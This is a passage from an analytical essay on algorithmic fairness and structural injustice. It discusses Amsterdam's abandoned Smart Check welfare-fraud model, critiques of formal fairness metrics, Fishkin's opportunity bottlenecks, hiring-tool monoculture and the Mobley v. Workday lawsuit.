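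People can also absorb a new fact without changing the belief it was meant to correct. In two experiments described by Fang and White (2020), with 701 and 903 participants, Ivuoma Onyeador and colleagues told white Americans that racial disparities had persisted. The participants had overestimated how much progress the country had made. After learning of the disparities, they concluded that the past had been more equal than they had thought, rather than that the present was less equal.

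### Disagreeing about facts and disagreeing about values

The economists Ingar Haaland and Christopher Roth tested whether people who agree about discrimination also come to agree about policy. They asked Americans to estimate how many more applications someone with a Black-sounding name had to send to get a callback, then told some of them what a well-known hiring experiment had found. Fifty-five percent of respondents had overestimated the discrimination. The correct figure gave them a reason to worry less and gave those who had underestimated the discrimination a reason to worry more.

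Beliefs about discrimination converged as a result, including between Democrats and Republicans. Support for policies to help Black Americans did not converge in the same way, so the disagreement about policy evidently depended little on how much discrimination people thought there was. Someone can believe that employers discriminate and still think preferential hiring is unfair. Someone else can learn that employers discriminate less than she thought and still support preferential hiring because of slavery and segregation.

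Alesina, Ferroni and Stantcheva (2024), in *Perceptions of Racial Gaps, their Causes, and Ways to Reduce Them*, surveyed Black and white American adults and teenagers. Respondents disagreed about the size of racial gaps in income and mobility, but they disagreed most about why the gaps exist. Black respondents and white Democrats were much more likely to attribute them to past and present circumstances, and white Republicans to individual choices. Some of this disagreement is about facts, and the methods for studying discrimination can help with it. Some may be about responsibility, since two people can know the same history of a neighborhood and disagree about how far it excuses a resident who drops out of school.

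Researchers have to hold the facts fixed to isolate disagreement about values. Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden (2020) did this with national samples of Americans and Norwegians. Two workers had done the same online job, and one was due to receive $6 and the other nothing. Participants could move money between them. In one version, a lottery had decided who would be paid. In another, the payment went to the more productive worker. In a third, a lottery had again decided, but moving money reduced the total.

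In both countries, people accepted much more inequality when the winner had been more productive, and the cost of moving money mattered less. But Americans accepted more inequality than Norwegians did. More Norwegians split the money equally even when one worker had done better, and more Americans left the loser of a lottery with nothing. Everyone knew exactly why one worker was ahead, so they were disagreeing about fairness. (A $6 bonus is admittedly a long way from a social hierarchy.)

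The political left and right don't necessarily have opposite values. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* found no link between people's politics and their dislike of inequality in life satisfaction. Perhaps the two sides differ more in how often they think effort explains inequality than in how much they dislike it. If so, evidence about the causes of inequality could bring them closer together than the single-statistic experiments suggest, but only if both trust whoever produced it.

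### Disadvantaged communities

Green's proposal to give disadvantaged communities a strong voice draws on the philosopher Sandra Harding and the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, who helped develop standpoint theory. According to this theory, people's social position affects what they can easily know, and people at the bottom of a hierarchy can have an advantage in understanding it. Harding argued that research should start from the lives of marginalized people, because dominant groups have little reason to question arrangements that suit them. Collins described Black women who worked as servants in white homes as "outsiders within". They saw their employers' lives up close without sharing their social position, so they could see through claims of superiority that the employers took for granted.

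Neither of them thinks that belonging to a group is enough to give someone a standpoint. People achieve a standpoint by comparing their experiences and working out together what produces them. A woman whose manager passes her over for promotion may blame herself, but if she talks to other women who were passed over, they may discover that the manager never promotes mothers.

The theory is most convincing about things that outsiders rarely see. A person on welfare knows what a fraud investigation is like, which forms are confusing and what happens when a payment arrives late. Disadvantaged groups may also know more of the relevant history, and Fang and White report this hypothesis as a partial explanation of why Black and white Americans see racism differently. The advantage is less clear for questions about causes, since ten rejected applicants who discuss their experiences may all reach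 the same mistaken explanation.

Members of a group also disagree with one another. Justices Thomas and Jackson, who are both Black, drew opposite conclusions from the same racial gaps. Sevincer (2023), in *Political Ideology Outdoes Personal Experience in Predicting Support for Gender Equality*, found that people's politics predicted their support for equality better than their own experience did. According to PsyPost's *Political beliefs trump personal experience when it comes to support for gender equality* (2023), the research comprised four studies in the United States, Britain and Germany, which measured attitudes, intentions to sign petitions or join protests, and real donations. A defender of standpoint theory can reply that ideology may stop people from learning from their experience. If so, a city can't find the standpoint it wants just by inviting people of the right sex or race.

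A city also cannot assume that organized groups speak for everyone else. Green wants communities, social movements and reform advocates at the center of decisions, and cites the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which campaigns to abolish police surveillance, as a group that already thinks in the way he recommends. In a Gallup poll in the summer of 2020, 61 percent of Black Americans wanted the police to spend as much time in their area as they already did, 20 percent wanted more and 19 percent wanted less. The coalition may still be right about surveillance, and people can want officers nearby and object to how they behave. But a city that consulted only activists would get a misleading impression of what residents want. Surveys and randomly chosen panels would help, though they lose some of the shared reflection that standpoint theorists value.

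A second argument for involving these communities is that they have to live with the results, whether or not they know more than others. That is a good reason to give them a say even when they disagree among themselves, but it doesn't make their diagnosis correct. Other people, such as victims of crime or taxpayers, also have to live with the results.

### Experts and majorities

Experts are better placed than most people to estimate how much of a gap comes from discrimination. Few people could work out unaided why a hit rate can mislead, or what happens when police records leave out the people officers ignored. Yet experts reach different answers from the same data. In a 2018 study led by Raphael Silberzahn, 29 teams of analysts used the same data to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine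 did not. The results differed because the teams made different but reasonable choices about method, not because of the analysts' prior beliefs.

Researchers' beliefs do sometimes affect their results. George Borjas and Nate Breznau reexamined an experiment in which 71 teams used the same data to estimate how immigration affects public support for social programs. Teams that favored immigration tended to report more positive effects than teams that opposed it. Wording can also influence readers. According to the review *Framing Inequality as Advantage versus Disadvantage*, an inequality can seem more or less legitimate depending on whether a writer says that the poor have less than the rich or that the rich have more than the poor.

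A panel of experts with different politics could reduce these problems by publishing its choices and showing how other choices would change the answer. It still couldn't say on scientific grounds whether a college should correct for unequal schooling, and an expert who answers that question is speaking as a citizen.

This is a reason to leave the choice to voters or their representatives. Green cites the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong and the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who consider choosing a fairness measure a political decision that people should make democratically. Wong would have officials publish the measure they chose, defend it with reasons that the people affected could accept as relevant, and let those people challenge it. Green would go further and put the policy itself to a democratic decision, including whether to use an algorithm at all.

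A majority may benefit from the hierarchy, or think it does. In *If you rise, I fall*, 594 white Americans read proposals such as one for banks to lend Latino homebuyers an extra $7.3 billion without changing the amount for white homebuyers. Participants tended to think such proposals would harm white people's access to resources, even though they had been told otherwise. A majority that reasons this way could reject a reform that would not harm it.

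Majorities don't always behave like that. The three-strikes petition from the train station got enough signatures, and in November 2012 about 69 percent of California's voters approved the change, though few of them were likely to face a life sentence. Discussion may help too. In 2019 the organizers of America in One Room brought 523 voters to Dallas for several days of briefings and small-group discussion, and Democrats and Republicans moved closer on many of the most divisive proposals. But even a thoughtful majority can outvote a minority on a matter that mainly affects the minority, which is one reason many democracies protect some rights from ordinary votes.

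A sensible division of labor would have experts estimate gaps and their causes, affected people say what the experts have failed to measure, and elected officials make the moral choice in public. But technical and moral choices are hard to separate. In the Richmond case about minority contractors, whether to use the city's population or its qualified firms as the baseline looked like a technical matter, but it decided most of the moral question.

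### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam involved all of these groups when it tried to build a fair model for detecting welfare fraud. In a recent national scandal, the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, many from immigrant families, of cheating on childcare benefits, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. Amsterdam shared several versions of its model with *MIT Technology Review*, the investigative group Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, which published a detailed account of the project in June 2025.

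Smart Check scored welfare applications and flagged the riskier ones for investigation, a choice caseworkers had previously made. Officials hoped it would reduce bias and needless investigations. The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets, earlier benefit claims and the number of registered addresses. It left out nationality, sex and age, as well as postal codes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each fact, so that caseworkers could see why a score was high.

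Although the model did not use nationality, in early tests it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants from immigrant backgrounds. The city wanted the burden of mistaken investigations to fall equally on different groups, which is the part of separation that concerns false positives. The developers therefore reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted for more and others for less.

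To see how a standard form of reweighting works, suppose the files show that 160 of 400 investigations of Dutch nationals found a problem (40 percent), as did 60 of 100 investigations of foreign nationals (60 percent). The overall rate is 44 percent.

| | Number of files | Weight of each file | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, problem found | 160 | 1.10 | 176 |
| Dutch, no problem | 240 | 0.93 | 224 |
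| Foreign, problem found | 60 | 0.73 | 44 |
| Foreign, no problem | 40 | 1.40 | 56 |

After reweighting, 44 percent of each group's cases involve a problem. A model trained on this data is less likely to treat facts common among foreign nationals as warning signs. Using this method comes close to assuming "we're all equal", so it makes the model less accurate about foreign nationals if they did make more mistakes, perhaps because the forms were in Dutch.

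The adjusted model wrongly flagged Dutch and foreign applicants about equally often on the old data. In 2023, the city tried the model on almost 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at identifying applications that deserved a closer look.

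There are two likely reasons why the correction didn't carry over. First, the training files covered only people officials had already chosen to investigate, much as police records cover only the people officers stopped. Those investigated may differ from ordinary applicants. Second, a pilot of this size contains few wrongly flagged people in each group, so chance could account for part of the gap.

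The city had also consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included welfare recipients and their advocates. The council opposed the project. Its members worried about discrimination and about what a mistaken investigation would do to people already in a precarious position, and they objected to treating people who needed help as suspects. The council had no veto, and the city went ahead with the pilot. Rutger Groot Wassink, the elected official responsible for welfare, ended the project in November 2023 after seeing the results. It had cost roughly half a million euros.

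Better metrics and models could have met some of the objections to Smart Check, but not others.

| Objection | Could a better metric or model have met it? |
|---|---|
| It wrongly flags one nationality more than another | Yes, with more testing on live applications |
| Fixing one gap opens another, such as between men and women | Partly, because the city can't equalize every comparison |
| It is no better than caseworkers | Yes, if the data allow more accurate predictions |
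| A mistaken investigation harms people | Partly, because fewer mistakes would help, but gentler investigations might help more |
| It treats people who need help as suspects | No |

The council's fear of discrimination was reasonable, but only the statistical tests showed that the pilot was biased against Dutch nationals, which few people would have guessed after the childcare scandal. A better model might have removed that bias, but even a perfectly accurate one would have given every applicant a fraud score, so it could not have satisfied a council member who thought the city should not approach applicants with suspicion. An official could answer that taxpayers are entitled to some checks and that a good model would disturb fewer honest people. Error rates don't settle this disagreement, because it is about what welfare recipients and taxpayers owe each other.

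Ending the project did not settle it either. Caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, and they can be biased too. Applicants no longer received a score, but those who disliked being under suspicion were still under suspicion.

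## Why critics look at the whole opportunity structure

When Amsterdam dropped its fraud model, it did not change how an investigation affects welfare applicants or how much they need the benefit. Many critics of formal fairness think these things matter more than how officials choose whom to investigate. They study the opportunity structure, the whole network of tests, credentials and decisions through which people reach jobs, housing, education and other valued goods. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the debate about making algorithms fair focuses on the wrong thing, because an algorithm's statistical properties are a poor guide to what happens to people.

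### Accurate predictions and wider gaps

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to a company. In the first group 60 are qualified, and in the second 40 are. An algorithm that never errs selects exactly the qualified applicants. The table compares it with an algorithm that is right about only 60 percent of the qualified applicants and 60 percent of the unqualified applicants in each group.

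| | First group | Second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor: total selected | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Weaker predictor: qualified people selected | 36 | 24 | |
| Weaker predictor: unqualified people selected | 16 | 24 | |
| Weaker predictor: total selected | 52 | 48 | 4 |

If a predictor is right about a share *a* of people, it selects a share *ap* + (1−*a*)(1−*p*) of a group with base rate *p*. The gap in selection rates between two groups is therefore (2*a*−1) times the gap in their base rates. With *a* = 0.6, a 20-point gap in base rates produces a 4-point gap in selection rates.

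The perfect predictor satisfies both separation and sufficiency. The weaker one satisfies only separation, because its error rates are equal across the groups but 69 percent of the people it selects from the first group are qualified, compared with 50 percent from the second. A company that switched from the weaker predictor to the perfect one would pass more fairness tests but widen the gap between the groups. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, use examples like this to argue that the usual tests measure fairness against the decision maker's goal. "Merit" in these tests means whatever the decision maker wants more of, such as productivity.

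This doesn't make the weaker predictor the better choice. Both select 100 people, but the weaker one rejects 40 qualified applicants, 16 of them from the second group, and selects 40 unqualified people instead. A coin toss would close the gap completely but reject even more qualified applicants. The people selected by mistake may not benefit either, if they soon lose the job or can't repay the loan. The size of a gap therefore doesn't measure the quality of a prediction. A company could keep the accurate predictor and train more people from the second group, which would narrow the gap without rejecting anyone who is qualified.

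Kasy and Abebe also object that fairness tests ignore whatever happens outside the algorithm. They imagine a population in which half the people belong to a disadvantaged group and half of each group is productive. Members of the advantaged group have one unit of income from elsewhere, and a job adds one unit. A subsidy leads employers to hire everyone in the disadvantaged group as well as productive people in the other. Productive members of the advantaged group end up with two units and everyone else with one. If the government abolishes the subsidy, employers hire only productive people. The hiring now passes the test, because everyone with a job is equally productive, but a quarter of the population has nothing. (The example leaves out the taxpayers who paid for the subsidy.)

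A fairness requirement can even hurt people without helping anyone. In another of their examples, an employer hires everyone whose work is worth more than it costs, and the average productivity of those hired is 2 in one group and 1.5 in the other. When a new rule requires equal averages, the employer complies by dismissing the less productive half of its workers from the second group. The employer loses the profit from their work, and nobody in the first group gains.

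Kasy and Abebe then estimated how different versions of the COMPAS score would affect time in jail. One version lowered Black defendants' scores by one point and raised white defendants' scores by one. Another gave a 10 to everyone who went on to reoffend and a 1 to everyone else.

| | Average days in jail, Black defendants | Average days in jail, white defendants | Racial gap | Interquartile range, all defendants |
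|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores adjusted by race | 49.1 | 36.9 | 12.2 | 23.8 |
| Actual scores | 53.0 | 29.5 | 23.5 | 25.0 |
| Perfect prediction | 65.9 | 42.9 | 23.0 | 59.9 |

Kasy and Abebe conclude that inequality grows from each version to the next as the scores come closer to equal predictive value. This is true overall, but the racial gap grows only when the adjustment by race is removed, and it stays about the same under perfect prediction. Perfect prediction does increase the differences between individuals, as the last column shows, probably in part because it gives everyone an extreme score. The estimates also depend on what Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption, that defendants with different scores but the same recorded characteristics are otherwise comparable.

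Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, gives a more everyday example. A company promotes the employees it expects to add most to profits. Its algorithm passes over two Black employees because it predicts that one will have children and the other will care for elderly relatives. An economist testifies that the system is unbiased because it maximizes profit as intended. Kasy would ask how the promotions affect people's welfare, and would give more weight to those who are worse off. A defender of formal fairness might answer that a company is entitled to promote people for the work they do. That answer is a claim about what companies owe their employees, which the economist took for granted by judging the system only on profit.

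Finally, Kasy and Abebe ask who gets to choose an algorithm's goal. They propose working backward from decisions to the priorities that would justify them. Suppose a training place costs €1,000 and would raise one job seeker's income by €2,000 and another's by €500, but an employment service trains only the second. If it knew these effects, it must value an extra euro for the second person at more than €2 and an extra euro for the first at less than 50 cents. Kasy and Abebe treat these implied weights as a measure of people's social power. If the service misjudged the effects, however, its choice would reflect that mistake rather than its priorities. The Austrian employment service may have made such a mistake when it assumed that expensive programs did little for people with poor prospects.

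### Advantages and ordinary institutions

In *Where fairness fails*, Anna Lauren Hoffmann (2019) argues that research on algorithmic fairness has inherited three weaknesses from antidiscrimination law. Researchers look for individual culprits, focus on a limited set of goods, and consider one kind of disadvantage at a time while neglecting how other people come to be advantaged.

The dispute over Harvard's admissions shows how an analysis can overlook advantage. The plaintiffs' economist left out recruited athletes, children of alumni and other favored applicants, which was sensible for a study of how Harvard treated ordinary applicants. But a college could give 300 of its 1,000 places to favored applicants and treat racial groups equally in filling the other 700. An audit of the 700 would find nothing wrong, even though ending the preferences for the 300 might be the easiest way to widen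 access to the college.

Whether researchers start with advantage or disadvantage affects which remedies they think of, even though an advantage for some applicants is a disadvantage for the rest when places are limited. A researcher who starts with disadvantage tends to ask what the losing group needs, such as tutoring or extra points. Starting with advantage makes it more natural to ask whether the winners should keep their privileges.

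Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (2022) uses Iris Marion Young's account of structural injustice to develop Hoffmann's complaint about culprits. Fairness measures mostly come from theories about how to distribute goods. Young objected that such theories tend to take for granted the institutions that produce and distribute those goods. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to someone like Sandy, Young's example of a single mother who cannot find an affordable apartment near her work. The bank may have correctly predicted her chance of repaying, but that chance depends on her rent, her commute, the price of childcare and the hours her employer offers. The landlord, the employer and the bank can all follow the law and treat her politely, and equalizing the bank's error rates would not change her circumstances.

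Employers can also harm someone together without any of them being prejudiced. Fish and Stark (2022), in *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair*, model a hiring market in which firms offer a candidate low wages because they expect other firms to do the same. The candidate may be as skilled as people with better offers. The market can still satisfy the usual comparisons between groups, as well as tests that compare similar individuals or compare a person with a hypothetical counterpart of a different race or sex. Finding the problem requires looking at what the firms expect of each other.

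Lending gives a clearer idea of what changing the structure could mean. Zhang and Hosoi prove that, under some conditions, every cutoff a bank could choose will either keep the gap between two groups or harm the better-off group without helping the worse-off one. They then change the penalty for late payment. If an on-time payment again adds 5 points to a borrower's future chance of repaying and a late one subtracts 10, a borrower with a 60 percent chance of paying on time loses a point on average, because

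0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1

If a late payment subtracts only 5 points, the same borrower gains a point on average. The break-even chance falls from 67 to 50 percent, so a bank could lend to many more people without expecting to damage their finances. This is a version of Green's structural reform because it reduces the harm from a bad outcome without changing the prediction. But someone has to bear the cost of the lighter penalty, and some borrowers might pay late more often.

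### The warrior society

In Bernard Williams's warrior society, only warriors enjoy wealth and esteem, and the contest to become one is unequal. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin in arguing that the obvious remedy, giving every child the same food and training, would not be enough.

Suppose the society sends every child to a warrior academy from birth, so that all have the same preparation, and the final contest measures fighting ability perfectly. A girl who would have made an excellent scribe or potter can still complain that the society offers no good life except a warrior's. She had an equal chance to prepare for that life, but it requires strength and courage in battle, and she did not choose her natural talents. Adding points to her score would only push out another child, because the number of warriors is fixed.

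Luck egalitarians would sympathize with her, since they object to disadvantages that come from unchosen talents. They might tax the warriors and send her money. Fishkin worries instead that money alone would not let her spend her life making pots if the society had no place for potters.

How the society tests its children can also be a problem. If everything depends on one contest, a child who would fight well but throws the javelin badly has no second chance. Coaching can also raise children's scores more than it improves their fighting, which favors families who know the test. A society with several tests would overlook fewer people, even if it had only one role.

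Fishkin calls his alternative "opportunity pluralism". He argues that a society should have many ideas of success, fewer goods whose value depends on beating other people to them, many routes to each good, and many independent authorities that decide who gets these goods.

Someone who defends merit can accept this description of a good society but doubt that it applies to algorithms. Jain and colleagues partly agree. They accept that the choice of an algorithm rarely determines which roles a society rewards, so they focus on the routes people can take to existing roles.

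### Bottlenecks and their severity

In Fishkin's theory, a bottleneck is a narrow place in the opportunity structure that people must pass through to reach many valued goods. The blog post *Updated Links to Posts about Bottlenecks (here and elsewhere)* (2014) gives the examples of a test such as the SAT, a college degree, the ability to speak English and membership in a favored caste or racial group. Fishkin chose class when asked which bottleneck deserves the most scrutiny today, according to the University of Texas School of Law's *‘Bottlenecks’ Exposes Obstacles* (2014).

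A bottleneck's severity is how much it constrains people. It depends on two things:

- Pervasiveness is the range of people and opportunities the bottleneck affects. A certificate that every employer in the country wants is more pervasive than one that only a few law firms want.
- Strictness is how firmly it controls access to those opportunities. An absolute requirement is stricter than a strong preference, which is stricter than a weak one.

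The warrior contest is as severe as possible because it controls access to every valued good and nobody can get around it. The requirement to hold a medical license is very strict but less pervasive, since people without one can do almost any other job. A weak preference for tall people could still matter a great deal if every company had it.

A bottleneck is legitimate to the extent that its limit on opportunity is justified. The medical license is justified because it protects patients, while a rule that only doctors' children may study medicine has no justification. Jain and colleagues distinguish two parts of an algorithm's legitimacy. Mathematical legitimacy is how accurately the algorithm performs its assigned task, and social legitimacy is whether that task is a justified basis for limiting the opportunity. The hospital score that predicted patients' costs had a good deal of mathematical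 legitimacy but little social legitimacy, because the program was meant to serve medical need.

They then sort four familiar complaints about algorithms by which property is at fault.

| Complaint | How it arises | What is wrong with the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Patterned inequality (Eidelson) | Decisions based on predicted success favor groups that already do well | Severity |
| Algorithmic monoculture | Many decision makers use the same or similar models or data | Severity |
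| Compounding injustice (Hellman) | A wrong someone has suffered counts against them | Legitimacy |
| Relational harms | The model ignores unequal power behind its data, such as biased policing behind arrest records | Legitimacy |

The table is useful because the remedies differ. Better evidence that a test predicts performance makes the test more legitimate but no less severe, while adding another route to the same job makes it less severe even if the test itself doesn't improve. Some cases belong in more than one row. If many hospitals used the spending score, it would be a severe bottleneck as well as an illegitimate one. The two complaints about severity concern different people. A pattern of inequality harms a recognizable group, while a monoculture can shut out individuals who have nothing in common except a low score.

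Jain and colleagues argue for "algorithmic pluralism", in which no set of algorithms severely limits access to opportunity. They consider variety in the parts of the models, the criteria, the decision processes, the decision makers, and the people who get opportunities, but regard only the last as essential. If ten companies build different models that all reject the same applicants, the variety in models does not help those applicants.

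Jain and colleagues separate these kinds of pluralism by imagining a very rich society where one algorithm gives 99 percent of people a good life. Each year the algorithm changes and excludes a different 1 percent. There is only one decision maker and one criterion, yet almost everyone has many chances. They count this as pluralism of opportunity.

The example may not persuade everyone. Whoever controls the algorithm has power over the whole population, even if they use it kindly, and could decide next year to exclude the same people permanently. A relational egalitarian would object to that dependence, and presumably Fishkin would too, since he wants many independent authorities. Having several decision makers protects against future abuse as well as helping to spread opportunities today.

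### One screening tool and many employers

Hiring software is a plausible example of a monoculture. Jain and colleagues cite a report that more than 60 percent of Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten largest federal agencies used the same screening service. Sharing a tool makes sense for each employer, because few can afford to build a good one.

Suppose five employers each use a tool that wrongly rejects 20 percent of qualified applicants. If the tools err independently, the chance that all five reject a given qualified person is

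0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032

or about 3 in 10,000. If all five use the same tool in the same way, the chance is 20 percent. Qualified applicants get past four of the five tools on average in both cases. But with the shared tool, 80 percent of them get past all five and 20 percent get past none.

No single employer would notice the difference, because each still rejects one qualified applicant in five. The tool could also have the same error rates for men and women, or for Black and white applicants, and so satisfy separation. A test that compares groups cannot detect that the same individuals are rejected every time.

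A hiring rule that seems reasonable for one company may become a serious obstacle when others adopt it. Jain and colleagues give the example of rejecting people with gaps in their employment. If one employer has this rule, a parent who stopped work to raise a child can apply elsewhere. If every employer has it, she may never get back to work, and no employer can see this from its own records.

In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to measure the problem. They divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems erred independently. For the five employers, the result is 0.2/0.00032, or 625. In their experiments on standard fairness datasets, models that shared training data produced more uniform outcomes, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups.

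Connor Toups, Bommasani and colleagues extended this work to commercial systems in 2023, using 11 datasets of text, speech and images. They found some inputs on which all the available systems failed. When one system improved, most of its gains were on inputs that another system already handled correctly. The study covered tasks such as speech recognition, so it shows that commercial systems can fail on the same inputs, but it doesn't measure how often employers reject the same applicants.

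In a 2025 study closer to current hiring technology, Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared more than 350 large language models on test questions and on a résumé-screening task. In one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If two models guessed at random among the three wrong options on a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Employers who buy from different vendors may therefore get less variety than they expect.

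However, independent errors are an unrealistic standard, because five human recruiters who read the same badly written résumé will also tend to reject it. Showing that software has made things worse would require comparing how often the same qualified people fail with shared tools and with human recruiters, which is hard because employers rarely pool their records. Jain and colleagues want the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to collect this information, but the agency recently voted to propose collecting less data from employers.

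Employers have some reason of their own to avoid a monoculture. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that companies can make worse hires overall by sharing an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the alternative each would use alone. When two companies rely on the same ranking, both will probably overlook a candidate it underrates, whereas if they use separate rankings, one may hire a good candidate the other missed.

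Jain and colleagues also suggest using some randomness when the tool can't reliably distinguish between candidates. Suppose an applicant is near the cutoff at five employers that share a tool. With a fixed cutoff, she gets the same result at all five. If each employer instead held a separate lottery among borderline candidates, with a 50 percent chance of success, she would have about a 97 percent chance of getting through at least once. Employers would lose little if the candidates are equally promising, though rejected applicants might find a lottery hard to accept.

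### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a hiring software supplier can be liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's algorithm had discriminated against him on all three grounds (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He claims the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

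In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that in June 2026 a court again refused to dismiss claims against the company. Neither decision means that the software discriminated.

The current dispute is about whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people to join the age discrimination claim if Workday's AI features had "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, and more than 15,000 have signed up. The plaintiffs also want nationwide classes for claims about race, sex, age and disability. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to reject those classes and break up the group suing over age discrimination, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class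 Action* (2026). The hearing on both requests is on March 9, 2027.

Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" that the plaintiffs challenge. More than 11,500 organizations use its software, but the case concerns three features that each customer can turn on and configure. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and the third helps recruiters find past applicants. Workday says two companies built the features using different data, and that there is no evidence the features scored most of the people who joined the age claim.

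In Fishkin's terms, the argument is partly about whether there is one bottleneck or thousands of small ones. Workday has enough customers that its software could be pervasive, but we can't tell from the customer count how many employers used the disputed features. It is also unclear how strict the bottleneck is. Automatically rejecting people based on a score is much stricter than showing the score to a recruiter, who may glance at it or ignore it. Because the features compare applicants with particular jobs, the same person could score well for one vacancy and badly for another.

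Workday points out that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair reason not to blame the software for every rejection. But most job applications fail, so we learn little from finding both outcomes in both groups. It would be more useful to compare how often similar applicants succeeded with and without the features. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data they had obtained did not include it.

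Even a victory for Mobley would not establish a right against monoculture, because discrimination law addresses practices that burden protected groups. A tool that rejected the same 20 percent of qualified people everywhere would be hard to challenge under that law if those people were evenly spread across races, sexes and ages.

### Responsibility for the structure

Workday's legal defense is about who made particular decisions, but developers and employers can make a broader moral version of it. A company with one vacancy cannot create careers for everyone it turns down, and a software vendor doesn't fund schools or set rents. It seems unfair to hold either answerable for a society it did not design and cannot change. There is also the democratic objection that an unelected vendor would be making policy for thousands of employers if it adjusted its scores to correct social inequalities.

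Some critics, such as Zhang and Hosoi, acknowledge the debate about responsibility but start from the assumption that data scientists and decision makers are responsible for their systems' social consequences. Defenders of formal fairness dispute this assumption. The philosopher Wilfried Hinsch suggests a more limited standard, in which a selection procedure must impose proportionate burdens on individuals and be compatible with a just overall distribution. An employer could meet it without having to bring about the just distribution itself.

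Young separates responsibility from blame, a distinction Kasirzadeh applies to algorithms. Blaming means singling out whoever caused a past harm. That works for an employer who refuses to hire Black applicants, but not for a housing shortage that thousands of people helped to produce by acting normally. Young thought everyone who takes part in such a process shares a responsibility to help change it, mainly by acting with others. *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* (2022) also uses the idea of structural injustice to assign responsibility for biased AI, with healthcare as its example.

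Shared responsibility need not be equal. Young considers people's power over the process, the privileges they get from it, their interest in changing it and their ability to act collectively. A large hiring vendor has a lot of power, since it chooses the default settings and may be able to see how one applicant fares with many employers. The employers benefit from cheap screening. Rejected applicants have the strongest interest in change but little power alone. Trade associations or unions can organize action that no single company or worker could.

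Young's theory is a reasonable reply to the complaint that companies cannot fix society, because it makes them responsible for only a share of the work, but it is less clear about what that share is. Two vendors could accept all of Young's considerations, then one might publish a report on repeated rejections while the other redesigned its product, and neither could clearly determine from the theory whether it had done enough. The theory also gives companies no authority to correct inequalities as they see fit, so the democratic objection still counts against secret adjustments to scores, though much less against measuring a problem and telling regulators about it.

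In her foreword to Young's book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum doubted that blame could be left out altogether. If people have a responsibility to act and do nothing, they seem to deserve blame eventually. A vendor may be blameless for not knowing that its tool rejects the same qualified people at hundreds of companies. The vendor would be harder to excuse if it could easily have checked and chose not to, or if it found the pattern and kept selling the tool unchanged.

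## Judging legitimacy without agreement on injustice

Judges have to make bail decisions whether or not anyone has established why base rates in Broward County differ. Officials and companies therefore need ways to decide whether to use an algorithm while people still disagree about which inequalities are unjust and what would prove that a social hierarchy exists. They can ask how severely the algorithm limits people's options, whether it does what its developers promised, or whether the people subject to it had a say and can challenge the result.

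### Severity first

Jain and colleagues quote Green's remark about contested notions of injustice in a footnote, then set the problem aside. They believe their argument would hold under other accounts of legitimacy, because a severe bottleneck warrants action even if it is legitimate. An illegitimate bottleneck does too, but time and money are limited, so they would start with the severe ones. They follow Fishkin, who thinks a justified rule that blocks many opportunities deserves more scrutiny than an unjustified rule that blocks few.

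Severity also seems easier to observe than legitimacy. To judge whether a decision is legitimate, one has to examine the reasons for it, but Jain and colleagues think one can judge severity from the pattern of outcomes alone. They imagine a rich society in which one algorithm excludes a different 1 percent of people from a good life each year. If the algorithm picks the 1 percent at random, then over 50 years about 60 percent of people never miss out, and fewer than 2 percent miss out more than twice. If it picks the same people every year, 1 percent of the population misses out for all 50 years. An audit of any single year would find the same exclusion rate in both cases, but one could see the difference in records that follow individuals over time, without relying on a theory of racial or sexual hierarchy.

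The example also shows why Jain and colleagues favor some randomness in decisions about people whom the predictions can't reliably tell apart. They recommend it especially where one decision maker acts alone or different models keep producing the same results, because a wider choice of models would not help there.

The Austrian employment service was a single decision maker of this kind. Under its tiers, a man with a 27 percent chance of finding work would have been in the group that got the most help, but a woman with the same record and a 24 percent chance would not have been. If the model couldn't reliably distinguish 24 from 27 percent, the service could have held a lottery for training places among everyone who scored between 20 and 30 percent. Both would have had the same chance of a place, and the service would not have had to decide whether the difference between their scores was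 unjust.

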